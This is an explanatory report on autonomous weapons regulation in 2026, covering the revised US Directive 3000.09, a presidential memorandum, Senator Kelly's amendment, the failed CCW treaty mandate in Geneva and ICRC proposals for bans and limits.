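The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". An officer could exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each attack.

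Other parts of the directive support that judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators must have enough training to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The directive also requires hardware and software testing. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The legal duty therefore falls on people, even if the weapon selects the target. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the revision clarified the approval process without adding major new limits.

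On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against shortening tests or leaving commanders less room for judgment. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may have changed some of the 2023 requirements.

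CSIS, a Washington research institute, also wants to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the software chooses who will die, a test of the drone alone would leave out the lethal decision.

In June, US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a rule would apply even to a machine that had passed every test.

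### The United Nations talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported binding rules or were open to them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

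The conference instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker during the last night. By 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. Russia had reportedly objected to both original phrases. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that the states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

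The expert group already has a draft, which an ICRC (2026) advocacy paper describes as having two tiers: a ban on autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, and restrictions on the others. The ICRC's own plan has the same structure. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain (ICRC, 2026). It would limit where and for how long armies could use the rest, keep them away from civilians, and require that a person can intervene and switch them off.

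Some of these rules turn on how well the machine works, while others require a human role or set limits whatever the machine can do:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of hardware and software | US directive of 2023 | Machine's performance |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US directive of 2023 | Human judgment |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | ICRC proposal | Machine's performance, and how well people understand it |
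| Ban on weapons that target people | ICRC proposal | Type of target, whatever the performance |
| Limits on place and duration | ICRC proposal | Conditions of use, whatever the performance |
| Supervision and ability to intervene | ICRC proposal | Human judgment |

The existing laws of war are harder to classify, because states disagree about what those laws require. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that the laws already call for human assessments of the particular context. If so, an army could not leave those assessments entirely to a machine, even one that made them better than people do. If the law instead requires only that attacks comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, a commander with good evidence that the machine would comply might lawfully rely on it.
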